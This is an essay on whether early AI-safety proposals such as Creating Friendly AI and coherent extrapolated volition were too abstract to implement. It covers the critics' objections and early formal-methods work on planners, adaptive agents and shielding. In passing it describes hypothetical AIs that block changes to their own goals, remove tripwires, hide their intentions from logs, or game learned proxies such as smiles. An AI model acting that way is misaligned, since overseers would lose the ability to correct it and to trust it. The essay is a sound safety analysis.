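# Were early AI-safety proposals too abstract to implement, and did formal methods answer the objection?

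## What did the first proposals for safe AI say?

AI safety is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does what people intend without harming them, even if it becomes more capable than the people who built it. An early proposal appeared in fiction in 1942, when Isaac Asimov gave his robots three built-in laws. Detailed designs came about sixty years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a goal system that would keep an AI benevolent while it improved itself. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) rewrote the part of the theory that describes what such an AI should aim at.

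Critics have called both works too abstract to implement. They have meant several different things by that, and we need a few terms to tell them apart.

### What a safety proposal has to supply

A proposal for safe AI has to specify what the machine should do and avoid, describe a mechanism that produces this behaviour, and give outsiders a reason to believe the mechanism works. Engineers have names for these three parts, and a set of traffic lights can illustrate them.

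A specification is an exact statement of what a system must and must not do, for instance "the two roads never have a green light at the same moment". Where outcomes come in degrees, a designer may prefer a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that the system tries to maximise. The junction's might subtract one point for every minute a driver waits and a million for every collision. The machine need not store these numbers as a list. Yudkowsky reminded readers of SL4, a mailing list where he discussed his proposals, that the original mathematics derives utilities from decisions. If a set of decisions obeys certain consistency axioms, expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) can summarise it. To choose well, the controller also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that predicts the effects of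 actions, such as how fast a queue grows when the light stays red.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification in every case covered. An engineer might prove that no sequence of sensor readings can make a junction's controller turn both lights green. Model checking automates this by using a program to search every reachable state of the model, in this case every reachable combination of light colours and timer values, for one with two greens. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or HOL, is software that checks each step of a formal proof. With one, the engineer could prove the rule for junctions with any number of roads, whereas checking them one at a time would never end.

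The specification for traffic lights fits on one line, but nobody has a one-line specification for an AI that makes plans in the world at large. Yudkowsky tries to manage without one in both of his proposals.

### *Creating Friendly AI* (2001)

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI designed to stay benevolent as it grows more capable. He required that any solution work without limiting the AI's intelligence or giving it false beliefs, since such measures fail in the long run. The AI must therefore accept correction because it has reasoned that correction is a good idea.

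An ordinary goal system would instead resist having its goals changed. Suppose an AI holds goals G1, G2 and G3 with complete certainty, and a programmer tries to delete G3. The AI's future self will pursue all three goals if it blocks the deletion, but only G1 and G2 if it allows it. Blocking better serves the goals it has now, so it blocks. This argument assumes only that the AI plans to achieve fixed goals, not that it has a survival instinct or feels resentment.

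Yudkowsky's repair was to make the ends uncertain. Under what he called external reference semantics, the AI's goals are hypotheses about something outside itself, "Friendliness", of which the programmers have better knowledge. Whatever a programmer types is then evidence. He worked through a case in which the AI thinks some action X is 90% likely to be Friendly, and imagines 100,000 possible worlds:

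| | Programmer calls X Friendly | Programmer calls X unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer objects, only the worlds in the middle column remain possible. X is unFriendly in 9,000 of those 9,009 worlds, or 99.90%, so a single objection overturns the AI's 90% confidence that X is Friendly. Approval raises that confidence to 99.86%. Silence raises it to 95.24%, because the programmers in this example object more readily than they approve.

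The same arithmetic gives the AI a reason to stay correctable. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. More information from the programmers could improve the description, so an AI that cuts them off is working against its own goal.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI with probabilities attached to its goals also had to distinguish its idea of Friendliness from Friendliness itself. Without that distinction, if certain signals raise or lower the probabilities, the goals will probably become proxies for the signals, and the AI will pursue the signals. A goal system with adjustable probabilities can be mathematically identical to one with adjustable weights, and calling the weights probabilities changes nothing. He explained this in prose and in box-and-arrow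 diagrams, and warned that the diagrams resemble the AI's thoughts about as closely as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind.

The scheme is also circular, as he pointed out, because the AI trusts the programmers' statements on the basis of their statement that they are trustworthy. He considered this harmless as long as that statement is true. But an AI that caught its programmers in a deliberate lie might have grounds to doubt nearly everything they had told it, including the instruction to listen to them.

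His answer, called causal validity semantics, was to have the AI reason about the causes of its own goals. The AI treats its code and goals as the end of a causal chain that runs back through the programmers' keystrokes to their intentions, and it looks for accidents along the way. Someone who means to type "friendly" but sees "frqendly" on the screen corrects the typo. Software bugs, bits flipped by radiation and programmers' false beliefs count as the same kind of accident. In the most ambitious version, the programmers could tell the AI that its whole architecture was a mistake, and it would rewrite itself as they should have written it.

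Comic dialogues in the book show what each layer is for. A programmer tells an AI with fixed goals to love its mummy and daddy, and it starts turning the universe into copies of him. When the AI has the higher goal of satisfying the programmer, it offers to rewire his brain to maximize his satisfaction. With causal validity semantics, it accepts his correction at once, but it has already transformed the Midwest. Only an AI with further training, including ethical rules and practice on earlier mistakes, asks before acting.

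The theory is less developed at the point where the causal chain has to end. Yudkowsky relied on a rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause, but traced back far enough, the rule leads to a lifeless universe with no valid causes in it. He admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part". He proposed that the AI's principles, taken as a whole, should judge each separate principle, and that they should rest on what nearly all humans have in common. He argued that if everyone's preferences were overlaid, the selfish ones would largely cancel, since each favors a different person, while the altruistic ones would add up. He left it to the AI's later development to determine how to represent preferences so that they could add and cancel in this way.

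The practical recommendations were much more concrete. Yudkowsky tied each feature to a stage of development instead of a date. An AI needs external reference semantics by the time it can resist changes to its goals, and he thought programmers could add them to any existing system that stores its goals as explicit statements. It needs causal validity semantics by the time it understands its own design. He recommended that commercial projects with a serious chance of surpassing human intelligence build each structural feature one step before it becomes necessary, and teach the tenth of the Friendliness content that provides nine-tenths of the benefit.

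He also described a "flight recorder", which combined deterministic hardware with a tamper-proof log of every input so that investigators could reconstruct the AI's exact state at any past moment. An AI that decided to hide its intentions would then have to fool every analysis tool invented afterwards, because investigators could always re-examine the moment of decision. Replaying the complete record would take as much computing as the AI had used over its whole existence, so he expected only very rich projects to afford a full flight recorder. Others could use frequent snapshots and a readable log of the AI's thoughts. An engineer in 2001 could have drawn up a budget for the flight recorder, which nobody could have done for causal validity semantics.

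### Coherent extrapolated volition (2004)

The 2004 essay split Friendly AI into three problems. The first is to keep a goal intact while the AI rewrites itself. The second is to choose something good for the AI to do. The third, which Yudkowsky considered the hardest, is to design a framework for the goal that does not wipe out humanity by default. For example, an AI trained to make people smile could cause extinction by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for solving the second problem.

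Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, and he argues that a helper who hands over box A has not really helped. CEV would have an AI act on humankind's volition, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had developed further in directions they themselves approve of.

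Knowing more settles the matter of the boxes. If Fred thought faster, he might replace an elaborate plan for reaching a banana with the simple one he would have found after another week's thought. Being more the person he wishes he were matters when Fred decides to kill Steve. If he decides out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would believe it more strongly as he matured, then the killing is not part of his volition. The extrapolation also has people grow up together, because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would have turned out differently.

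Yudkowsky says that an AI gets from Fred's brain to Fred's volition by taking its knowledge of Fred's brain and of the world and doing "something complicated". He calls this process the dynamic. He also offers three measures of how an extrapolation has gone, which he describes as ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in a man who would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as he is today.

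A population's extrapolated volitions are "coherent" on a point when many of them agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and the rest do not strongly disagree. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a firm, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something about. For example, if people now living would probably treasure cheesecake once extrapolated beyond what their present selves could understand, that would be quite a good reason to stop anyone from destroying cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it.

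The AI must not force wishes to cohere when they do not. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing in this sense, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He meant CEV only as an "initial dynamic" whose first task is to work out what code humanity would like to run in its place.

He openly acknowledged that the proposal was unfinished. Two days after writing the rules on coherence and influence, he declared the essay obsolete because he had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant one. He made those rules optional and left the old text in place to show that he was still working on the proposal. He had not decided whether it would need a "Last Judge", a person who inspects the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. He also conceded that a selfish majority might use the process to disenfranchise a kinder minority, and he saw no way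 to rule this out in advance without taking the decision away from humanity.

### Four meanings of "too abstract"

Chess illustrates the different things a proposal can lack. A request for a program that plays "beautifully" lacks an exact definition. A request for one that never loses from a winning position is exact, but someone still has to supply an algorithm. Following every line of play to its end and working backwards would work, but it takes more computation than any computer can do. Even a practical algorithm may not fit the systems that people build. For example, a method for checking hand-written rules about good positions is little use on a program that evaluates positions using millions of learned numbers.

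Critics have used "too abstract" for all four of these defects, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, mathematics can make a vague goal exact, but pursuing that goal may still take too much computation. Ben Goertzel, whose praise appears at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, later raised a more pessimistic doubt, questioning whether a method exists at all. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee the Friendliness of an advanced AI by any means.

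CEV defines its terms better than the other proposals, but still not well. Even Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, acknowledged that it avoided the undefined words, such as "valid" and "good", that the institute's earlier guidelines had relied on. But Yudkowsky gave no scale for how strong or how muddled a wish is, so nobody could calculate when the strong wish of 10% of people outweighs the muddled wish of 60%. Other researchers later tried to supply the missing formulas.

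Yudkowsky's essay gives no algorithm, as he acknowledged: "It doesn't say how to do it." The closest it comes is an idealised experiment in which one would insert new knowledge into a detailed model of someone's mind, let the modelled mind think for a year or mature for fifty, and see what it then wants. He expected a generally intelligent AI to learn the task, and thought that programming it by ordinary methods was far beyond hopeless.

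The amount of computation can't be calculated without an algorithm, but the description suggests it would be large, because it involves modeling some six billion minds and their influence on one another. Yudkowsky hoped that a population would be easier to predict than a person. An approximation might establish with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, and that could be enough for emergency help. He was less sure what to do if an accurate model of a person would itself be a person, and told readers to ask him again in a year.

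CEV presupposes an AI that can model human minds, rewrite its own code and keep its purpose intact throughout, and no one in 2004 had such an AI. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, later restricted the proposal to extremely advanced AI that you are already "extremely confident" you can align on complicated targets.

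## Who called the proposals too abstract, and why?

The people who called these proposals too abstract mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that advanced AI would be dangerous. They included a computer scientist with his own theory of safe machines, an AI developer who had held a post at the Singularity Institute, and a charity evaluator who was repeatedly asked about the Institute. Several also objected to the Institute's politics or management, often in the same essay, which makes their objections to abstraction harder to separate from the rest.

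### Hibbard's undefined words

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to SL4 and to a second mailing list on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task instead of one specialty. Hibbard (2003) examined a short list of design recommendations that the Institute had published. The recommendations used the words "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and referred to "programmers' intentions", without rigorous standards for any of them. He looked for standards in the corresponding parts of *Creating Friendly AI* and found that the programmers, or the AI itself, would have to decide what the words meant.

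He objected to the missing definitions for a political reason. He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs, and an undefined word would let them choose whatever meaning suited them. He wanted a public movement to press for regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development. We can assess his demands for definitions and regulation separately, because a company could ignore exact guidelines, and even an honest programmer would struggle to implement vague ones.

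Hibbard also argued that only a superintelligence could work out what was Friendly, because the AI would have to know most humans well enough to divide their minds into "panhuman", "gaussian" and "personality" layers, and then derive a shared altruism from the first two. He found no rigorous account of what should guide the AI until then, so the proposal lacked a procedure as well as a definition. Finally, he objected that Yudkowsky had modelled intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, and had neglected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. If so, the theory would not fit the machines that people actually built.

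Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceding the point about definitions and calling his book "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would refer only to things that physically exist, sensory information that reaches the AI, and computations that the AI knows how to perform. A year later, CEV did not meet this demanding standard. He also agreed that the theory would remain unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. In the meantime, he would keep a young AI from meddling in the real world, and if it had to act, it might as well do what the programmer said.

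He rejected Hibbard's other criticisms. He argued that reinforcement learning follows from Bayesian reasoning, and that a non-Bayesian form of reasoning would be like a perpetual motion machine. He also thought that anyone who knew how to give an AI any chosen values would know how to give it fair ones, so he worried less about politics than about people whose definitions had effects they did not expect. He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them. If so, abstraction was a more serious problem than Hibbard had claimed, because even a careful reader could not have built anything safe from the text alone.

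In a further reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) argued that rigour had to come from the AI's initial values, and that trying to control its thoughts was the wrong approach. A baby starts with simple values about touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and develops these into love for its mother through learning. He argued that an AI could start with simple measures of human happiness and develop them in the same way. He also clarified that his earlier objection was to Yudkowsky putting ordinary parts of intelligence into his theory of safety, and denied having claimed that non-Bayesian reasoning exists. For example, one recommendation required the AI to model the causes of its own creation, which Hibbard said any sufficiently intelligent mind would do anyway.

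CEV dropped the undefined words, but in December 2005 Hibbard doubted that its extrapolation would produce an answer, because a prediction of what humanity would want is a range of possible futures with probabilities attached, and there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by requiring the attempt to fail safely. Hibbard asked how a safe failure by one group would stop another group from building a superintelligence by other means. He also noted that Yudkowsky had used his example of the tiny smiley faces to ridicule basing an AI's values on expressions of happiness, yet elsewhere in the essay expected his own system to recognise human screams. Hibbard asked why one system could recognise emotions reliably and the other could not.

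His own plan by then was to have an AI recognise happiness and unhappiness, combine everyone's into one number by some formula, and learn the behaviour that raises that number in the long run. Unhappiness would count for more than happiness, and the future would count heavily. This was closer than CEV to something an engineer could start on, because it used an existing kind of learning.

In a 2001 article, Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more powerful machines as their values. Yudkowsky thought this obscured the main difficulty. He quoted the article in a draft book chapter and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that Yudkowsky had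 no grounds for assuming a poor implementation.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered on 6 June by describing how a machine would learn what a smile is. While it is young, people show it examples and correct its mistakes. It cannot yet make molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they are not smiles, and the rule it learns may well count them. Becoming more intelligent makes it better at satisfying that rule but gives it no reason to adopt the one its trainers had in mind. Once it can make molecular smileys, the frowns of a few billion people count for little against the vast number of "smiles" it can produce. He argued that the problem affects supervised learning in general, so Hibbard could not escape it by promising a better algorithm without exhibiting one. If that were enough, Yudkowsky could claim that Friendly AI needs only a computer program, and that the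 choice of program is "an implementation issue".

Hibbard pointed to his revised 2004 design, which had two sets of learning processes. The first would keep updating its idea of what humans and happiness are, reinforced by the agreement of whoever it currently recognised as human. The second would learn how to act, reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. The revision does keep the machine's idea of happiness up to date, but the "humans" it has already recognised also confirm its idea of what a human is, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. I think Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, though the same charge applied to CEV, which had no algorithm either. In the same message, Yudkowsky disowned *Creating Friendly AI* and called it a legitimate example of what not to do.

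### Goertzel and the meaning of "provably"

Forum readers complained that people discussed Friendly AI alongside immortality and the conquest of the galaxy without any concrete idea of how to build it. Ben Goertzel had a concrete idea of how to build AGI, but not of how to prove it safe. He was developing OpenCog, an open-source system that the Institute had helped fund, and he had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute. In 2010, some commenters on his blog told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially equivalent to killing everyone.

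In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he could find no clear published argument for the Institute's view, so he reconstructed one from four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. The second is that human values are so fragile that an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. The third is that an AGI that reaches a certain level will probably go through a "hard takeoff", improving itself too fast for anyone to stop it. The fourth is that a hard takeoff will probably end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel found the first reasonably plausible and doubted the other three.

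Goertzel then asked what "provably" could mean. A proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, so a "provably safe" AGI would be one whose safety follows from mathematics and assumptions that some responsible party believes. Nobody had said who that party was, and physicists might later revise the laws that the proof relied on. Even if someone proved that a certain kind of AGI always achieves a goal G, they would still have to define safety as G to use the theorem. Goertzel doubted that this was feasible, because people understand their values largely through empathy and experience, and only partly through explicit statements.

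He also objected that provably safe designs might need too much computing power. He had sketched an AGI design called GOLEM, which he thought was a possible path to provable safety and closer than anything the Institute had made public, but it needed far too much computation to run. He strongly suspected that any general intelligence that could run on realistic hardware would be fundamentally unpredictable. If he was right, people cannot build the designs they can prove safe. He based his suspicion on neuroscience and his own design work and had no theorem to support it, so it remained a conjecture about every future design.

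Goertzel proposed to build early AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, and to study their ethics and intelligence together. Researchers would develop a theory from what they observed, and humanity would then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He thought an AI would best learn human values by interacting with people, though he accepted that this offers no guarantees. His plan works only if humanity survives the early experiments. He thought humanity would, because a hard takeoff seemed very unlikely to him before a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. Someone who expected these early systems to start a hard takeoff could not accept his plan, even if they found the alternative too vague.

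### Karnofsky and the tool that only makes suggestions

People repeatedly asked the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Institute. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, discussed the Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who thought well of its work. In the transcript and emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released, Karnofsky compared building safety tools for AGI to designing Facebook before the Internet or even the computer existed. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and said that starting too early was much better than doing nothing. Dario Amodei, who joined the call and later led the AI company Anthropic, thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened. Both sceptics doubted that a theory written in 2011 would fit later systems, and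 a sharper definition of "friendly" would not have reassured them.

Karnofsky also suggested a kind of AI that might not need the theory, and sketched it in a few lines of code. The program works out what the user wants and turns that into a utility function. It predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, scores each outcome, and shows the user the best action. An "agent" would carry out that action, but this "tool" only displays it, as Google Maps displays a route without driving the car. Tallinn replied that the prediction step hid all the potential problems, and that someone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a trivial loop, for example one that keeps asking which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

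*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, May 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. Part of Karnofsky's case was that the Institute had several properties of an ineffective charity. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, largely agreed with him about its past competence, and in the comments on the post he listed repairs such as consolidating the bank accounts. The rest of Karnofsky's critique did not depend on the state of the accounts, and repairing them could not settle whether CEV is computable.

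Karnofsky said that the Institute's arguments were too vague for him to rebut tightly, because he could not tell which of several possible answers it would defend. But his most serious objection would have applied to an exact theory too. Even if the Institute had a formal argument that its AGI's utility function was Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he would still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that in cryptography, after decades of practice, people still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rely on a wrong definition of security. Karnofsky added that the AGI's model of the world could be flawed in a way that showed up only after it had made large changes. He thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed no experiments before the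 one trial that would decide the outcome.

Yudkowsky (2012) returned the charge of vagueness in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, writing that telling an AI to make suggestions and do nothing else is "just more English". Karnofsky's program had four components that nobody knew how to write. It had to understand what the user wanted, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan to the user.

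He used a Rubik's Cube to show why the search is hard. A program can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns will do to the cube. Even so, it took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody could yet compute the shortest solution for every position. An AI planning in the real world would have to settle for a good plan rather than the best one. The plan it found would depend on its search method as well as its utility function, so it could surprise even a user who had specified the utility function perfectly.

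The explanation step can also go wrong, as Yudkowsky illustrated with a forum reader's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports, with 99.999% reliability, that he will die soon. He reads this and kills himself, which makes the report accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a forum thread on the tool proposal, identified an ambiguity that helps to explain such cases. "Predict the outcome of this action" can mean the outcome if people carry out the action or the outcome if the program prints it, and these differ whenever people react to what they read.

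Yudkowsky also denied that he expected a proof to guarantee safety. He said that most of the work is choosing the right thing to prove, and that most provably stable goals would be lethal. He wanted a proof that the AI's goals would stay the same when it rewrote itself because he thought failure was certain without one. He also questioned the 90% figure, because human wishes are only finitely complicated and he did not see how Karnofsky could know in advance that all 100 checkers would miss something.

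In the comments, Karnofsky said it was up to the Institute to formalise the problem, but then tried an exact example himself. He chose AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which would need unlimited computing power. He suggested that someone with an efficient approximation could compute its plan, print it in readable form, question it and adjust the program until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not represent the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind. It weighs a huge set of programs that predict its next sensory input. Its utility depends only on that input, so a designer can tell it to make its camera show a healthy patient but not to make the patient healthy.

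He offered a simplified version of the problem. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, patterns called gliders travel across the board. He asked how to define an agent that would try to make gliders, given unlimited computing power but no advance description of what its universe is made of. Nobody had such a definition. The puzzle is useful because it rules out slow computers as the obstacle and isolates the problem of definition. The two men got that far only by using an equation, after a year in which people had argued about tools in ordinary language.

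Karnofsky was not persuaded that any of this favoured proofs. He said that Google Maps does not think as he does, yet it makes good predictions about roads and its interface helps him understand them. Ordinary developers build such interfaces and improve them by trial and error, which he thought was faster and safer than proving everything first. Yudkowsky answered that the winning program in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and that it would be much harder to work out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky asked for cases where developers had needed proofs before running their software, and another commenter named cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation software. In both cases, though, engineers can say fairly exactly what would count as a failure.

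### Fox and Sotala on finishing the theory first

By January 2013 the question had become one of strategy. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (Fox and Sotala, 2013) described the Institute's plan as perfecting the theory, then using it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. The Institute led in theory because almost nobody else was working on it, but Fox and Sotala saw no reason to expect it to lead in building AGI. Its rivals were making systems like OpenCog, which combine many rough methods and have no single overarching utility function. A team free to use such methods would probably finish first, and a theory of ideal agents would not explain how to make its system safe. Even the Institute's own AGI would need compromises between the theory and the running code, so a proof about the design would not cover the system as built.

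They wanted work on imperfect safety measures to continue in parallel. As an illustration, they would prefer a 40% chance of achieving a measure that offers 40% safety to a 10% chance of achieving perfect safety. Multiplying the chance of success by the level of safety gives 16% for the first option and 10% for the second.

In the comments, Yudkowsky accused them of attacking a straw man, since he was not seeking perfect safety, and he rejected the 40% figure. An AI that improves itself may rewrite its code a billion times. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-hundred-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive all billion rewrites is about 1 in 22,000. A proof that covers every rewrite replaces a billion separate risks with the single risk that the proof or its assumptions are wrong. He argued that people who settle for a measure that seems to have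 a 40% chance of being safe never examine it closely enough to find that the real chance is close to zero.

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the AI rewrites itself that often, that the errors are independent, and that nobody catches one in time. Fox and Sotala had said that a pure-theory approach would make sense if a hard takeoff was certain to follow soon after the first AGI, but that nobody knew whether it was. They disagreed with Yudkowsky about this forecast, as Goertzel had.

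Another commenter proposed several layers of protection, so that a mistake in one would not be fatal. Yudkowsky accepted tripwires, which halt the AI when it does something suspicious, but only as a backup that might warn its designers to abandon their approach. An AI that can rewrite itself will keep a tripwire in its code only if its utility function ranks being suspended and examined above continuing to run. He called designing such a utility function a hard open problem.

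## Did tools for building in a safety rule already exist?

Seven years before *Creating Friendly AI*, two computer scientists at the University of Washington tried to build part of Asimov's First Law into a program. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked with a planner, a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal.

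"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Tender)" warns that robots and software agents could cause harm by doing exactly as they are told. A construction robot told to fill a pothole might do so but leave a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to reduce disk use below 90% might delete files that exist nowhere else.

### Writing "do no harm" as a constraint

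Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, but finding the best plan may require examining every plan. Making the agent prove each action harmless in a general logic of time would also take too much computation. They chose a weaker language with two kinds of constraint, "dont-disturb" and "restore".

A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every file that meets condition C at the start, C is still true after each action. For example, C could be "this file is on the backup tape or still on the disk". The agent must therefore avoid causing new violations, but it does not have to repair old ones. If its user tells it to keep someone's files private and one of them is already public, it can leave that file alone. Dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. If constraints instead require conditions to hold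 whether or not they held at the start, no algorithm can always tell whether the constraints contradict each other.

Now the user asks the agent to free some disk space, and the planner considers the command that deletes a file called paper.tex. Before adding any action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Deleting paper.tex breaks the rule if the file is not on tape, so the planner tries four repairs:

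- It can "disavow" the effect if that effect was already true at the start. This fails, because paper.tex exists.
- It can "confront" an effect that occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. This fails too, because the command deletes the file unconditionally.
- It can "evade" the violation by adding a step that makes the action harmless. Here it copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it.
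- Otherwise it must "refuse" the action and look for another way to free the space.

If every way of freeing the space would destroy files that have no backup, the agent turns down the request.

The check takes little computing time. That time grows in proportion to the number of effects multiplied by the number of conditions in the constraint, and here there is one effect and two conditions. It is harder to predict how the check changes the time for the whole search. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to consider, which can speed the planner up, but the shortest safe plan may be much longer than the shortest unsafe one, and in some cases the planner never stops. Weld and Etzioni reached these conclusions by analysis and reported no running times.

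A restore constraint is weaker, since it applies only to the final state and the agent puts the user's goal first. An agent that decompresses old mail to search it should compress the mail again afterwards, but if the only way to carry out an order leaves a file decompressed, the agent carries out the order anyway. The planner finds a safe plan before adding steps to clean up, so it can miss a tidier plan that required a different choice at the start. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they tried, probably because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

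All of this assumes that the agent has full and correct knowledge of the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable, listed effects. An agent that wrongly believed paper.tex was on tape would delete the only copy without noticing any violation. Weld and Etzioni said the most important assumptions to weaken were complete information and a static world. They made little progress on the second half of Asimov's law. They suspected that an agent responsible for preventing harm by others would annoy its users and might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers.

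### Checking the rule again after the agent learns

Weld and Etzioni's planner did not learn, but Yudkowsky was concerned with AIs that change themselves. Some research on that problem also predates his proposals. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, which first appeared in 2000, Gordon (2011) studied agents that alter their own plans while running. Gordon thought the First Law too general to implement directly and wanted designers to replace it with testable properties, such as "Never delete a user's file".

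Each agent's plan is a finite-state machine, a diagram of states with arrows showing which actions lead from one state to another. In Gordon's running example, set on another planet, one rover collects samples and passes them to a second rover, which carries them to a lander that transmits data to Earth. The plans have two, two and three states, so there are twelve joint states. One rule is that the second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. Another is that whenever the first rover delivers something, the lander must eventually receive something. Few readers could tell from the three diagrams whether the plans satisfy either rule, but a model checker confirmed that they satisfy both.

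The agents then learn by making small random changes to their plans and keeping the useful ones. A change might break a rule, so an agent has to verify its plan again after each change. Gordon looked for changes that could never break a rule, which would make this repeated check unnecessary.

Suppose the lander's transmitter fails and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. This removes some of the possible action sequences and adds none, so if every sequence in the old plan obeyed the rules, every remaining sequence does too. The same argument covers any deletion and any rule of this kind, though the agent must separately check that it still has a usable plan.

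Redirecting an action is less simple. Suppose an action used to take the agent to a new state and now leaves it where it is. No action becomes possible that was impossible before, so a rule that says "never" still holds. A rule that says "eventually" can fail, because the agent may now repeat the action forever and never reach the required response. For a single plan, Gordon's results come to this:

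| Change to the plan | Rule that says "never" | Rule that says "eventually" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or an action | Always safe | Always safe |
| Redirect an action along an existing arrow, or back to the same state | Always safe | Check again |
| Add an arrow or an action | Check again | Check again |

When several agents each learn separately, deletions are still safe, but the guarantee in the second row no longer holds, because a change that is harmless within one plan can open a new path through the joint plan.

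For changes that needed another check, Gordon wrote programs that examined only what had changed. The largest tests used three randomly generated plans of 45 states each, which combine into 91,125 joint states. After a change that allowed an extra action on an existing transition between states, a full check of an "eventually" rule took about 48 minutes on average. The fastest partial check took six millionths of a second, roughly half a billion times faster.

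That comparison overstates the short check's advantage, because the full search found every violation, 12,553 on average, while the short check gave a single verdict. The short check never approved a plan that broke the rule, but half of its verdicts on these plans were false alarms, as were a third of its verdicts on plans of 25 states. A more general shortcut took about 40 minutes, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 48. For "never" rules, the fastest check was exact and took two millionths of a second instead of a fifth of a second.

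Yudkowsky later argued that an AI that rewrites itself a billion times needs one proof that covers every rewrite. Gordon already had such a proof for an agent that only makes deletions, however many it makes. An AI that designs better versions of itself would also have to add things, and in Gordon's system each addition requires a new check of a list of states that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

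### Blocking unsafe actions

Gordon could inspect an agent's whole plan. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning stores its behaviour in a large set of learned numbers, which are much harder to verify. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues avoided this difficulty by checking the network's actions instead. Their "shield" either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

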